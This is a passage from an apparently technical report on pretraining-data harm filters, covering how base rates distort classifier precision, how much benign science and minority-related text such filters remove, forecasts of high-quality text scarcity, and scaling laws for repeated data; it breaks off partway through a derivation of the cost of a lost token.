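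The amount of text removed also depended heavily on the classifier's threshold. After the main pretraining run, O'Brien and colleagues trained on a smaller mixture with more scientific text. The blocklist flagged 9.36% of those documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5, and to 4.96%, about two and a half times as much, at the team's preferred threshold of 0.0105.

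#### Why the test scores don't carry over

The blocklist's test scores differ greatly from these corpus figures. On a test set of 30,330 documents, 36% of which were targets, the blocklist had a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%.

Precision in the test doesn't carry over to the corpus, because target documents made up 36% of the test and perhaps 1% of the corpus. Recalculating precision with the corpus's base rate, as the last section suggested, fails badly here.

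The paper doesn't list the blocklist's false-positive rate, but its counts imply a rate of about 69%. With 98% recall, the blocklist caught about 10,600 of the 10,809 targets. For precision to be 44%, it must also have flagged about 13,500 of the 19,521 benign documents. On the corpus, the blocklist flagged only 8.42% of all documents, so its false-positive rate there must have been far below 69%. A developer who combined the test rates with a 1% base rate would predict a precision of 1.4%, while the estimate from Llama's labels is about 11%.

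| | Test set | Corpus, using Llama's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of documents that are targets | 36% | about 1% |
| Precision | 44% | about 11% |
| False-positive rate | 69% | about 7.5% |

The false-positive rate is so high on the test set because its benign documents are close to the boundary with harmful text. Many are general biology papers, or lectures, exams and articles that a language model wrote from such papers. Another 6,637 are web documents that Llama judged benign. The team drew these from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so every one counts as a false positive. On a version of the test without Llama's labels, precision rises to 58%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 53%.

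This was a sensible way to build a test for the classifier, which sorts through what the blocklist flags, but it makes the blocklist look very bad.

The same choice biases the blocklist's measured recall upward. Every web document that counted as a target came from the pile the blocklist had flagged, so the blocklist couldn't miss any of them. The other targets were scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and the team had extracted the blocklist's terms from papers of the same kind. The 98% recall is therefore good evidence about virology papers, but recall could be much lower for a forum post or lecture that explains the same material in everyday words, and nobody measured that. If recall on such text is much lower, the base rate is above 1%.

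### One classifier at two thresholds

A test set drawn at random from the corpus avoids most of these problems. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used a language model to label 50,000 random documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and held some back for testing. They targeted medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The model labelled each document by majority vote over five attempts, and scored an F1 of 0.89 against 300 documents that the researchers had labelled by hand.

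Their simple classifier turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sorts the documents into two groups using logistic regression, a standard statistical method. They used it at two thresholds. One cut the highest-scoring 5% of the corpus's tokens, with 94% precision and 51% recall. The other cut 20%, with 45% precision and 99% recall. They wanted high precision from the smaller cut because they later trained the model against those documents, and high recall from the larger one because it was meant to keep medicine out of the training data.

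These figures determine the base rate and the false-positive rate. At the 5% cut, 94% of the removed text was medical, which is 4.7% of the corpus. That was 51% of all the medical text, so medical text made up about 9.2% of the corpus. The other 6% of the removed text was benign, which is 0.3% of the corpus and gives a false-positive rate of about 0.33% of the benign text. The same calculation for the 20% cut gives a false-positive rate of about 12% and a base rate of 9.1%, which matches the first estimate, as it should for the same corpus.

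Now suppose that the target were a hundred times rarer, at 0.1% of the corpus, and that the classifier had the same recall and false-positive rate at each threshold:

| | Smaller cut | Larger cut |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 51% | 99% |
| False-positive rate | 0.33% | 12% |
| Precision at the actual base rate, about 9% | 94% | 45% |
| Precision at a base rate of 0.1% | 13% | 0.8% |
| Removal ratio at a base rate of 0.1% | 6.5 | 122 |

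The classifier is just as good at telling the two kinds of text apart, but the share of its flags that are wrong has risen from 6% to 87%. On the 10-trillion-token corpus from the last section, the stricter threshold would remove about 33 billion benign tokens and the looser one about 1.2 trillion. Moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one would catch another 4.8 billion harmful tokens and remove about 245 more benign tokens for each of them.

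The 0.1% figures are only an illustration. Glarou and Jaggi measured the cuts in tokens but precision and recall in documents, and the calculation treats the two units as interchangeable. If medical documents are longer or shorter than average, the derived rates will be somewhat off. Medicine is also a large and distinctive subject. A filter for one dangerous topic within it would have to separate that topic from the rest of medicine, which would count as benign. Its false-positive rate at 99% recall could easily be higher than 12%.

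Little of this could have been inferred from the classifier's overall score. At the threshold that gave the best F1, the classifier scored 0.78 on the test set, and 15% of medical documents would have stayed in the corpus.

### Scores on artificial test sets

Chen and colleagues' filters got F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96 on synthetic documents. Even if those documents had been perfectly realistic, the scores would not show how much benign text each filter removes. If half the test documents were harmful, for example, a score of 0.94 could come from a classifier with 89% recall and no false positives, or from one with perfect recall and a 13% false-positive rate. On a corpus with a base rate of 0.1%, the first would have 100% precision and the second 0.8%.

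A published false-positive rate is more useful if the test is large enough. *SITO* (2026) evaluates a commercial system for moderating online messages, using harmless cases designed to be difficult. The system wrongly flagged 1.3% of the English ones. If 1% of real messages were harmful, 18% to 36% of its flags would be correct in the three categories where it made false positives. It made none in three other categories, but each had fewer than 120 harmless English cases. The true false-positive rate in those categories could therefore be as high as 3.2%, which would make only one flag in five correct.

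Artificial test sets can also misrank classifiers. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, compares results on artificial test sets and real user traffic. Harmful text makes up 44% of one of the test sets and all of another. Classifiers that flag a lot of text do well on sets like these because there is so little benign text to flag by mistake. On real user traffic, where only a few percent of messages were harmful, three systems had precision of 78%, 32% and 11%. The paper warns against using either ranking as a substitute for the other.

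Something similar may have happened to Chen and colleagues, whose higher-scoring model made the filter worse when they added it as a second check on real text. Besides the artificial test documents, another possible cause they suggest is that harm is hard to define in a prompt, and a classifier learns the finer distinctions better from labelled examples. They also read some of the documents their classifiers had flagged and judged them correct matches. That is reassuring about precision, although they give no count, and it can't show which harmful documents the filter missed.

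## What do models lose when benign text is filtered out?

False positives can leave a model with less training text overall, or with the usual amount but very little on some subject. Almost any decent text will make up for an overall shortage, but text on other subjects won't teach a model virology. So the results of a filtering experiment depend on whether the researchers replaced the text they removed, and what they replaced it with.

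### General benchmarks after an 8% cut

O'Brien and colleagues published the most detailed results. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a richer mix that included scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions. This final stage is called annealing. At each stage, the team filtered the data with either the blocklist alone or the blocklist followed by the classifier. The filtered models trained for slightly more than one epoch to make up for the removed tokens.

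The team tested general ability with four benchmarks. MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects, PIQA tests physical common sense, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can tell how an everyday scene is likely to continue. The last column below is the average score on two sets of biothreat questions, where guessing would score 25%.

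| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | General average | Biothreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.92% | 76.44% | 47.08% | 55.75% | 56.05% | 39.66% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 43.21% | 75.73% | 47.29% | 55.90% | 55.53% | 29.90% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 44.82% | 76.88% | 54.05% | 55.78% | 57.88% | 30.38% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 43.91% | 78.35% | 51.81% | 55.41% | 57.37% | 30.50% |
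| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 43.16% | 77.20% | 48.86% | 55.67% | 56.22% | 30.97% |

The strongest filter, which used the blocklist alone at both stages, lowered the model's general average by half a point. A mixed filter, which used the blocklist alone in pretraining and both steps in annealing, seems to have raised it by 1.8 points.

That improvement is probably not real. LAMBADA accounts for 95% of it, and the LAMBADA scores are unstable. Another table in the paper lists the unfiltered model at 51.87% on LAMBADA instead of 47.08%, while the mixed-filter model's score is almost the same in both tables. With the second table's figures for all four benchmarks, the mixed filter's lead shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.5. LAMBADA scores also rose by 8 to 10 points when the team briefly trained the two models on multiple-choice questions, so they can change a lot for reasons unrelated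 to filtering.

The fall on MMLU is easier to believe. MMLU is the only one of the four benchmarks that tests much academic knowledge, and the strongest filter lowered the model's score by 1.7 points. But the unfiltered model's MMLU score also differs between the two tables by an unexplained 0.8 points, and the fall is only about twice that.

The choice of annealing filter seems to have mattered more than the choice of pretraining filter. The two models with the blocklist alone in annealing averaged 43.2% on MMLU, and the two with the classifier averaged 44.4%. Adding the classifier in pretraining didn't raise MMLU, even though pretraining used ten times as much text. This may be because scientific papers made up 23% of the annealing tokens and most of the documents that the filters removed at that stage. For the mixed filter, the team filled the gap with documents that the blocklist had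 flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science about the same. With only one model per row, this is a guess.

### Is too little filtering the bigger worry?

O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed close to a tenth of the training data, much of it benign, but most benchmarks barely changed. In a blog post about the work, they say the results moved them toward the view that "underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering".

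This is fair evidence for a developer that, like this team, has plenty of data to spare. If the removed documents were of average length, the blocklist removed about 42 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens, and the filtered models made 1.09 passes over the remaining 458 billion. The removed documents were probably longer than average, because a long document has more chances to contain two listed terms. Even if they were twice as long, the models would have made only 1.2 passes. The team also had spare web text, since it later took another 25 billion unused tokens from the same corpus for annealing. A developer that already repeats its mathematics data five times, as Microsoft AI did, has much less data to spare.

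The same table also contains some evidence of overfiltering. The strongest filter and the mixed filter differ only in annealing, where using the stricter filter lowered MMLU by 1.6 points and the biothreat score by about half a point. The biothreat drop is well within the error on tests of 868 and 1,076 questions. If those differences are real, the extra filtering removed more general knowledge than biothreat knowledge.

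O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious in the paper itself, warning that removing so much text could affect models in unpredictable ways that standard benchmarks don't measure. They expect better classifiers to reduce the problem.

### Replacing everything from a larger pool

Chen and colleagues avoided a shortage of text by starting with a larger pool. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

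The harmless tests showed no significant drop at that threshold. They covered prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and a separate set of MMLU questions on chemistry and biology. But the hazardous-knowledge scores each have an error of 0.4 points. If that is a standard error and the other multiple-choice scores have similar ones, a real loss of about one point could fail to reach significance.

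Performance in chemistry and biology fell most when the filter was too aggressive. Performance on prose and code did not noticeably decline at any threshold the team plotted, and mathematics got worse at some thresholds and better at others, which looks like noise. You'd expect this pattern if most of the documents a weapons filter wrongly removes are about science.

The experiment can't be used to estimate how much a model loses for each benign token removed, because Chen and colleagues don't report what share of the corpus they removed and describe the models only as medium-sized. They also replaced everything they removed, so their results don't show what would happen if a developer had no replacement text.

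### Removing text and replacing nothing

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* did not replace the text it filtered out. Its "Filtered" models went through the same batches of text as the unfiltered ones, but the team masked the loss (the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce) on every document its classifier had flagged, so the models did not learn from those documents. For a model with 3 billion parameters, this masked 5.5% of the 500 billion training tokens. The team ran the same comparison on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens.

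The audit in the last section suggests that most of the flagged documents were benign. If at least 62% of the flagged tokens were also benign, the larger model lost at least 17 billion benign tokens, which were not replaced.

The team tested the models on eleven standard benchmarks, including MMLU, school science questions, trivia and grade-school mathematics. The paper plots the scores instead of listing them, and describes them as "broadly similar across methods". That held for both model sizes, before and after the team trained the models to act as assistants.

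A developer can apparently lose a few percent of its text without much visible damage, but this wasn't a demanding test. Training a model on 94.5% of its tokens is roughly like stopping an unfiltered model's training 5.5% early, and few benchmarks would show the difference. The larger model also had plenty of text for its size, about eight times the amount that, by a common rule, makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Small effects would have been hard to detect in any case, because the paper's error bars don't include the variation between training runs. When some of the team's other models scored slightly lower at the larger scale, the team couldn't tell whether the drop was random.

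### Errors concentrated in one subject

The earlier example of a bioweapons filter that deleted half of a corpus's biology assumed that all of its mistakes fell on that subject. Suppose instead that biology makes up 4% of the 10-trillion-token corpus, and that 80% of the text the filter wrongly removes is biology. The false-positive rate is still 1%:

| | Benign tokens | Wrongly removed | Share lost |
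|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 400 billion | 80 billion | 20% |
| Everything else | 9.6 trillion | 20 billion | 0.2% |
| Whole corpus | 10 trillion | 100 billion | 1% |

The model loses a fifth of its biology and almost nothing else. In general, the false-positive rate within a subject is:

subject rate = f × e / b

The filter removes a share f × e / b of a subject's benign text, where f is the overall false-positive rate, e is the share of the wrongly removed text that belongs to the subject, and b is the subject's share of all benign text. If f is 1%, e is 80% and b is 4%, the filter removes 20% of the subject's benign text.

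The share lost can be even higher in a narrower field. Suppose virology makes up 0.2% of the corpus, or 20 billion tokens, and 16 billion of the 80 billion lost biology tokens are virology. Then the model loses 80% of its benign virology text.

The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used shows the same pattern, though less extremely. By the last section's estimates, it removed about 7.5% of the benign documents in the corpus but about 53% of those in a test set of mainly biology papers. It also removed about 8.3 million documents from the annealing mixture. If four in five of those were scientific papers, the strongest filter removed about a fifth of the 31 million papers in that mixture.

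MMLU scores fell by less than two points after losses like these. One likely reason is that exam questions mostly test facts that appear in many places. A model can learn what a ribosome does from thousands of pages, so losing half of them hardly matters. Filtering can much more easily remove a result that appears in only two papers, but MMLU contains few questions about such results.

#### How large a replacement pool has to be

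In the example above, a developer needs 100 billion tokens of spare text to restore the total. To restore the biology as well, it needs 80 billion tokens of biology, which is harder to find. If the spare text has the same mix of subjects as the main corpus, only 4% of it is biology, and the filter will wrongly remove a fifth of that too. So 80 billion tokens of usable biology would take a pool of 2.5 trillion tokens:

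80 billion / (4% × 80%) = 2.5 trillion

This is 25 times as much text as the filter wrongly removed. A developer with a huge web crawl may have that much to spare, but may not after filtering for quality and removing duplicates.

The replacement biology would also differ from what the filter removed. If the filter wrongly flags a textbook chapter on how viruses replicate as weapons material, it will probably also flag similar chapters in the pool, so the developer would end up with more botany and less virology. O'Brien and colleagues partly avoided this problem with their mixed filter, because its replacements were documents that the blocklist had flagged and a better classifier had then cleared.

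### What a medical filter did to biology

Glarou and Jaggi provide the clearest measurement of how filtering out one subject damages what a model learns about a neighbouring one. They removed the most medical 20% of their corpus and trained models of four sizes on the rest. Each model trained for as many steps as an unfiltered model of the same size, so text on other subjects replaced the medical text.

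The table below shows changes in loss relative to the unfiltered model, where lower loss is better. "General text loss" is the prediction error on ordinary pages of the kind that survived the filter. The other columns measure how poorly the model predicts the text of the correct answer to a question.

| Parameters | General text loss | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
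| 113 million | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 |
| 224 million | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.30 | +1.24 |
| 521 million | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.40 | +1.37 |
| 1,030 million | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |

The models got slightly better at predicting general text, presumably because they trained on more of it. The changes on general questions were small and went in both directions. On biology questions, the loss rose at every model size, by a quarter to just over a third of the rise on medical questions. If the loss is in natural-log units, as is usual, an increase of 0.4 cuts the probability of the right answer by about a third. If the loss is averaged over the answer's tokens, that is the average cut per token.

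A developer who looked only at general text would have thought the filter was harmless or even helpful. A test averaged over more subjects wouldn't have revealed much of the damage either. If biology questions made up 4% of a broad test, a 0.44 increase in loss on them would raise the overall loss by less than 0.02.

The damage showed no sign of disappearing as the models grew to a billion parameters. However, the filter was far more aggressive than one for a rare harm would need to be. By the last section's estimate, medicine made up about 9% of the corpus, so more than half of what Glarou and Jaggi removed wasn't medical. A filter that removed 1% or 2% of the corpus would probably reduce performance in biology much less.

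False positives may not have caused all of the damage. Medical pages contain a good deal of biology, so the models would have lost some biology knowledge even if the filter had removed every medical page and nothing else. The experiment doesn't separate that loss from the loss caused by wrongly removing biology pages. A real bioweapons filter would have the same problem, since a paper that counts as harmful may also explain a lot of ordinary microbiology. A better classifier can prevent false positives, but it still removes the useful knowledge in documents that the developer means to delete.

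### Text about women and minorities

Filters for offensive or sexual content make different mistakes from weapons filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier studied which people disappear from text when developers filter out such content. They grouped the Wikidata-listed people in their web samples by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

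For each of the five harm filters tested, a group of women had the highest removal rate. The classifier trained on abusive comments removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men. Profanity-check removed 0.89% and 0.21%. With Perspective API the rates were nearly equal, at 0.13% and 0.11%, but that filter removed very little overall.

These differences add little to the imbalance already present in the web corpus. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering. The list of mostly sexual words had the largest effect of the five, and applying its removal rates to the counts lowers women's share to 21.2%.

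Some of the removals were probably correct. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women whose mentions the filters removed, but it isn't among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such material isn't necessarily bad. They didn't label the sentences by hand, so it's unclear how much of the gap between men and women comes from false positives.

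The study may miss the more serious losses, because it counts only named people who have an entry in Wikidata. A sexual health page for gay teenagers would probably contain several words from the sexual word list, but it wouldn't be counted if it named nobody in Wikidata. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite earlier research which found that filtering in the web corpus C4 was associated with a reduction in words for vulnerable groups. They didn't train any models, so the effect on what a model learns about these groups is unknown. Replacing the lost text from a larger pool wouldn't correct the imbalance, because the new text would go through the same filter.

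### False positives that cost very little

Many wrongly removed documents would have taught a model almost nothing. The classifier in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, for example, flagged domain-registration lookups, search-engine spam and lists of piracy keywords. Removing a billion tokens of such text does the model little harm and may even help it.

The random samples that O'Brien and colleagues published from their annealing filter also include some mistakes that deprive a model of little. The filter flagged a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a forum question about protecting computer code from reverse engineering, and a set of French translation exercises that mention drought monitoring. A model can learn about oil prices from plenty of other pages. The team thinks the filters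 probably have high false-positive rates, with non-technical discussion of COVID-19 a common cause.

But the same samples include a study of gene regulation in patients with hepatitis B and a report on why immune cells attack transplanted lungs. Text like this is useful for medicine, whether or not it met the team's definition of biothreat proxy knowledge. Some of the filtering mistakes in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* were also minor, but others matter more, including those affecting chemical safety sheets and source code.

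Even if much of the text a filter wrongly removes is spam, losing the rest can seriously deplete the training text on one subject. In the 10-trillion-token corpus, for example, 60 billion of the 100 billion wrongly removed tokens could be spam and the other 40 billion biology, and the model would still lose a tenth of its biology text. Spam probably makes up a larger share of what a general harm filter wrongly removes than of what a bioweapons filter does, because spam pages are full of sexual and criminal vocabulary but seldom mention viral proteins.

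## Are high-quality training tokens running out?

Web text in general is not running out yet. The largest training runs with published figures use tens of trillions of tokens, and the web holds hundreds of trillions. But developers consider most of that text too low in quality to train on, and they already train on some of the best text more than once.

### The best-known forecast

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues wrote *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024) for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The paper forecasts when developers will use up public text written by people.

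The revised version starts with an estimate that Google's index holds 250 billion pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Its simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each figure, gives 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion tokens.

The 510 trillion tokens are raw text. From two earlier filtering experiments, they judged that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly hurting the model. That leaves about 50 to 200 trillion usable tokens, or fewer if many of the indexed pages are duplicates.

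They then adjusted the figure upwards because developers can train on the same text more than once. In a summary of the revision, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) put this "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They say that allowing for repetition raised their estimate by a factor of two to five, so the 300 trillion corresponds to only about 60 to 150 trillion tokens of unique text.

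The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. A projection based on this trend and on future computing power has a single training run needing the whole effective stock by 2028, with an 80% chance of this happening between 2026 and 2032. The projection assumes about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. Many developers train smaller models on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. If they use five times the standard ratio, the date moves to 2027, and at 100 times it moves to 2025.

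The original version predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024, according to the same summary, although Fortune (2024) gave the date as 2026. The prediction assumed a supply of about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half of it from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated text, which raised the estimated supply fivefold, before counting repeated use of the same text. The predicted date moved four years later mainly because opinions changed about which text is good enough and how many times a model can usefully be trained on it.

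### How scarce is text in 2026?

Outsiders can't check the forecast properly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing dataset sizes for several of their largest models. If the largest runs had grown from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 by a factor of 2.4 a year, they would now use about 58 trillion. Microsoft AI's 30 trillion is about half that, and a tenth of the effective stock that developers would have used up by 2025 in the most extreme scenario.

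Published token counts can also mislead, because they may include repeats. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* that the totals in developers' reports "might not be strictly unique tokens". Microsoft is unusual in reporting both total and unique token counts.

Recent forecasts still predict a shortage. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) estimates that training sets have grown by a factor of 2.7 a year and that developers could use all public human text before 2030. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, expect developers to train for several epochs because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that limits on the quantity and quality of data are already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pretraining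 runs, but gives no measurement of the effect.

How developers use their text is better evidence. Microsoft AI trained on its mathematics text more than five times on average while leaving at least 3.6 trillion tokens of general web text unused. The open corpus Dolma 3 repeats some of its high-quality documents two to seven times. Developers seem to prefer repeating good text to adding mediocre text. If they were short of text of any kind, they would presumably use the remaining web pages first. One of the filtering experiments that Villalobos and colleagues relied on also showed no benefit from using the rest of the text instead of repeating the best tenth.

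### What other filters remove first

*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many tokens each step of its text-cleaning pipeline removes from a sample of a 2025 Common Crawl release. Before cleaning, the sample has 424.9 billion tokens, about 80.8 billion of them in English. The percentages below are recalculated from the token counts.

| Step | Tokens removed | Share of all text | Share of English text |
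|---|---|---|---|
| Web-address filters and simple clean-up | 0.1 billion | 0.02% | – |
| Text not in English | 344.0 billion | 81.0% | – |
| Repetitive text | 19.4 billion | 4.6% | 24.0% |
| Basic quality rules, such as length | 5.8 billion | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| Too few common words, or unclosed brackets | 3.8 billion | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| Line-by-line cleaning | 4.3 billion | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Too many symbols or spaces | 0.4 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% |
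| **Left, subtracting these removals** | 47.0 billion | 11.1% | 58.2% |
| **Left, as the paper states it** | 37.6 billion | 8.8% | 46.5% |

The last two rows should match, but they differ by 9.4 billion tokens. The web-address row may explain most of the gap. The paper reports that the steps in that row removed about 1.5% of the text, but its token counts for them come to only 0.02%. The counts would match the percentages in a sample of about 6.5 billion tokens, so the team may have taken the counts from a smaller run. If the percentages are correct, the unexplained gap shrinks to about 3.3 billion tokens.

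The language step removes far more than any other, but the pipeline saves the text in other languages in a separate collection, which a developer building a multilingual model could use. The 81% figure overstates how much of the web is in other languages, since the step removes about two-thirds of documents by the paper's counts. The share of tokens is probably higher because the team counted them with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which splits text in most other languages into more tokens than English text.

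The next step, deduplication, cut the text of two later crawls by about a third, from 602 billion tokens to 398 billion. A pair of quality classifiers then kept 26.9% of a deduplicated sample. If these rates also hold for the first crawl, 47 to 58 of every 100 English tokens remain after the quality rules, 31 to 38 after deduplication, and 8 to 10 after the classifiers.

The classifier in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* flagged 5.5% of training tokens as harmful. Filtering out 5.5% of the 8 to 10 tokens left from the original hundred would remove about half a token. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, which removed 8.42% of documents, would remove less than one.

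This comparison understates the loss from a harm filter, because the tokens the filter removes at the end have already passed every quality test. But the developer could replace them with text that the quality classifiers rejected. To make up for a 5.5% loss, the developer could loosen those classifiers to keep about 28.4% of the text instead of 26.9%.

Gowtham and colleagues' results suggest that this would do little damage. They trained small models on text selected at five settings. The best setting kept 26.9% of the text and scored 50.7% on average across nine benchmarks, while one that kept 31.1% scored 50.3%. But a setting that kept 26.4%, slightly less than the best one, also scored 50.3%. They trained only one model per setting, so the differences could easily be noise. They also used the same number of training tokens each time, so the scores reflect the quality of the text but not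 any benefit from having more of it.

A crude harm filter can remove a lot of usable text. An earlier version of the pipeline used the word list from C4's cleaning process, which removes any document containing a listed word. That version kept 21.0 billion tokens after deduplication. The final version dropped the list and kept 27.2 billion, or 30% more, and its benchmark average rose from 44.7% to 45.5%. The team also added six line-cleaning rules, which may have helped the score but can't explain the extra tokens, because they only remove text.

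### Where more text could come from

Better filtering is one source of high-quality tokens. Gowtham and colleagues' pipeline keeps a document if either of its two classifiers rates it as high quality. They got 50 billion tokens from a single crawl, compared with 40 billion from DCLM, a widely used earlier pipeline. Their 3-billion-parameter model also scored 1.4 points higher than one they trained on DCLM's text. The gain in supply is useful but small compared with demand, which has been more than doubling each year.

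Developers can also have a model write new text or rewrite existing documents. Models can produce plenty of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36.5 trillion a year. The problem is quality, since models trained repeatedly on model output can drift towards uniform and unrealistic text. Synthetic text works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding.

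Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully replace missing human text in pretraining. It says that mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster in some cases, but doesn't make the final model better than one trained on real text. Forethought says that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that keeps some human text. So a developer may be able to supplement its good documents with synthetic versions, but it would still want the originals.

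New crawls may also add less human writing than their size suggests, because some of the new text is synthetic. Stanford HAI cites an estimate by the company Graphite that models have written more than half of newly published online articles since January 2025.

Private text is plentiful but hard to get. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously invade people's privacy. Licensing is more realistic. The New York Times, for example, agreed in May 2025 to let Amazon train on its articles.

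Estimates of how much training data images, audio and video could add vary widely. Epoch AI said in one forecast that they could plausibly triple the available data, while *AI in 2030* says they might increase it tenfold or more. Villalobos and colleagues thought that there were too few existing images and videos to prevent a shortage. The larger estimates depend on video teaching a language model as much as text does, which nobody has established.

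### Biology, chemistry and security

A developer filtering out weapons or hacking content needs to know how much good biology, chemistry and computer security text is left. None of these forecasts breaks the supply down by subject. Epoch AI expects specialist data to become more valuable as models improve, but doesn't estimate how much exists.

Training text on one subject can run short long before web text as a whole does. Microsoft AI, for example, had to repeat mathematics text that made up only about 1% of its unique text. Biology text could also run short, particularly if a developer wants papers and textbooks instead of health blogs.

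The extra sources may help these subjects less than others. A program can check whether code runs, but it can't easily check whether a model's explanation of viral replication is correct. Security text is a mixed case because some of it is code.

Paying people to write replacement text works only on a small scale. In the earlier example, a filter wrongly removed 80 billion tokens of biology. At 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, the pace Villalobos and colleagues use in a similar calculation, about 9,000 people would have to write every day for a year to replace them. Forethought notes that AI companies do pay experts for training data, but mainly for demonstrations of difficult work, where a small amount of text helps a lot.

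Developers could measure the supply in their own corpora fairly easily. Gowtham and colleagues already use lightweight classifiers to sort theirs by broad topic. With finer categories, a developer could count the unique tokens about virology or network security before and after each filtering step, and see how much of each the harm filter leaves in.

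## How does repeating data change the cost of a lost benign token?

A developer with no spare text has to make up for what a filter removes with extra passes over the rest, so how much a lost token matters depends on how quickly repeated text loses its value. If the plan was to use each page once or twice, one more pass is nearly as useful as fresh text and the lost pages matter very little, but after thirty planned passes another adds almost nothing.

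### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Researchers train many small models, fit the formula to the results, and use it to plan larger runs. The best-known version is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss on text the model did not train on, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is a floor no model can get below, because nobody can predict every next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too small a model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little text. The exponents a and b set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. If b is 0.35, doubling the text cuts the last term by about a fifth.

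The formula treats every training token as new, so it gives the same result for 100 billion fresh tokens as for four passes over 25 billion.

### Losses at four, sixteen and forty epochs

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, extended the law to repeated text. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, on subsets of the web corpus C4. In one set of experiments, they fixed the model size and total training tokens and varied only how many of those tokens were unique. A filter also reduces the number of unique tokens in a fixed total when there is no spare text to replace what it removes.

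The largest model in that set had 8.7 billion parameters and trained on 178 billion tokens. Its loss was 0.5% higher when it trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens than when all the tokens were unique. Smaller models' scores on 19 language tasks also showed no significant drop up to about four epochs.

A developer can also keep the corpus fixed and use more computing power to train for extra epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues found worthwhile gains from this up to about 16 epochs. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same results as showing no further gains after about 40. Some of the runs at 44 epochs failed, with loss rising partway through training.

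### Effective data

To fit these results, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the scaling law with effective data, D′, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text. They assumed that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximated as:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs minus one, and R* is a constant, fitted at 15.39, that sets how fast repeated text loses value.

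With that constant, the second pass over a corpus is worth 97% of the same amount of fresh text, the fourth 85%, the sixteenth 39% and the fortieth 8%. Effective data cannot exceed 1 + R*, or about 16.4, times the unique tokens. In practice the limit is lower, because nobody wants to spend compute on hundreds of epochs that add almost nothing. For this reason, Villalobos and colleagues used a maximum of five times the unique tokens in their forecast of the text supply.

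### The cost of a lost token

The formula gives the cost of losing unique tokens when the model size and the total training tokens stay fixed. Let k be the number of epochs. Two quantities matter:

- One unique token, used k times, is worth V = 1 + R* × (1 − exp(−(k − 1)/R*)) fresh tokens.
- One more pass over a token that the model has already trained on k times is worth w = exp(−(k − 1)/R*) of a fresh token.

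Removing a token loses V but frees k places in the training run. The developer fills them with extra passes over other tokens, each worth w. The net cost is V − kw effective tokens. As a share of the effective data, the loss for each 1% of unique tokens removed is:

1 − kw/V percent

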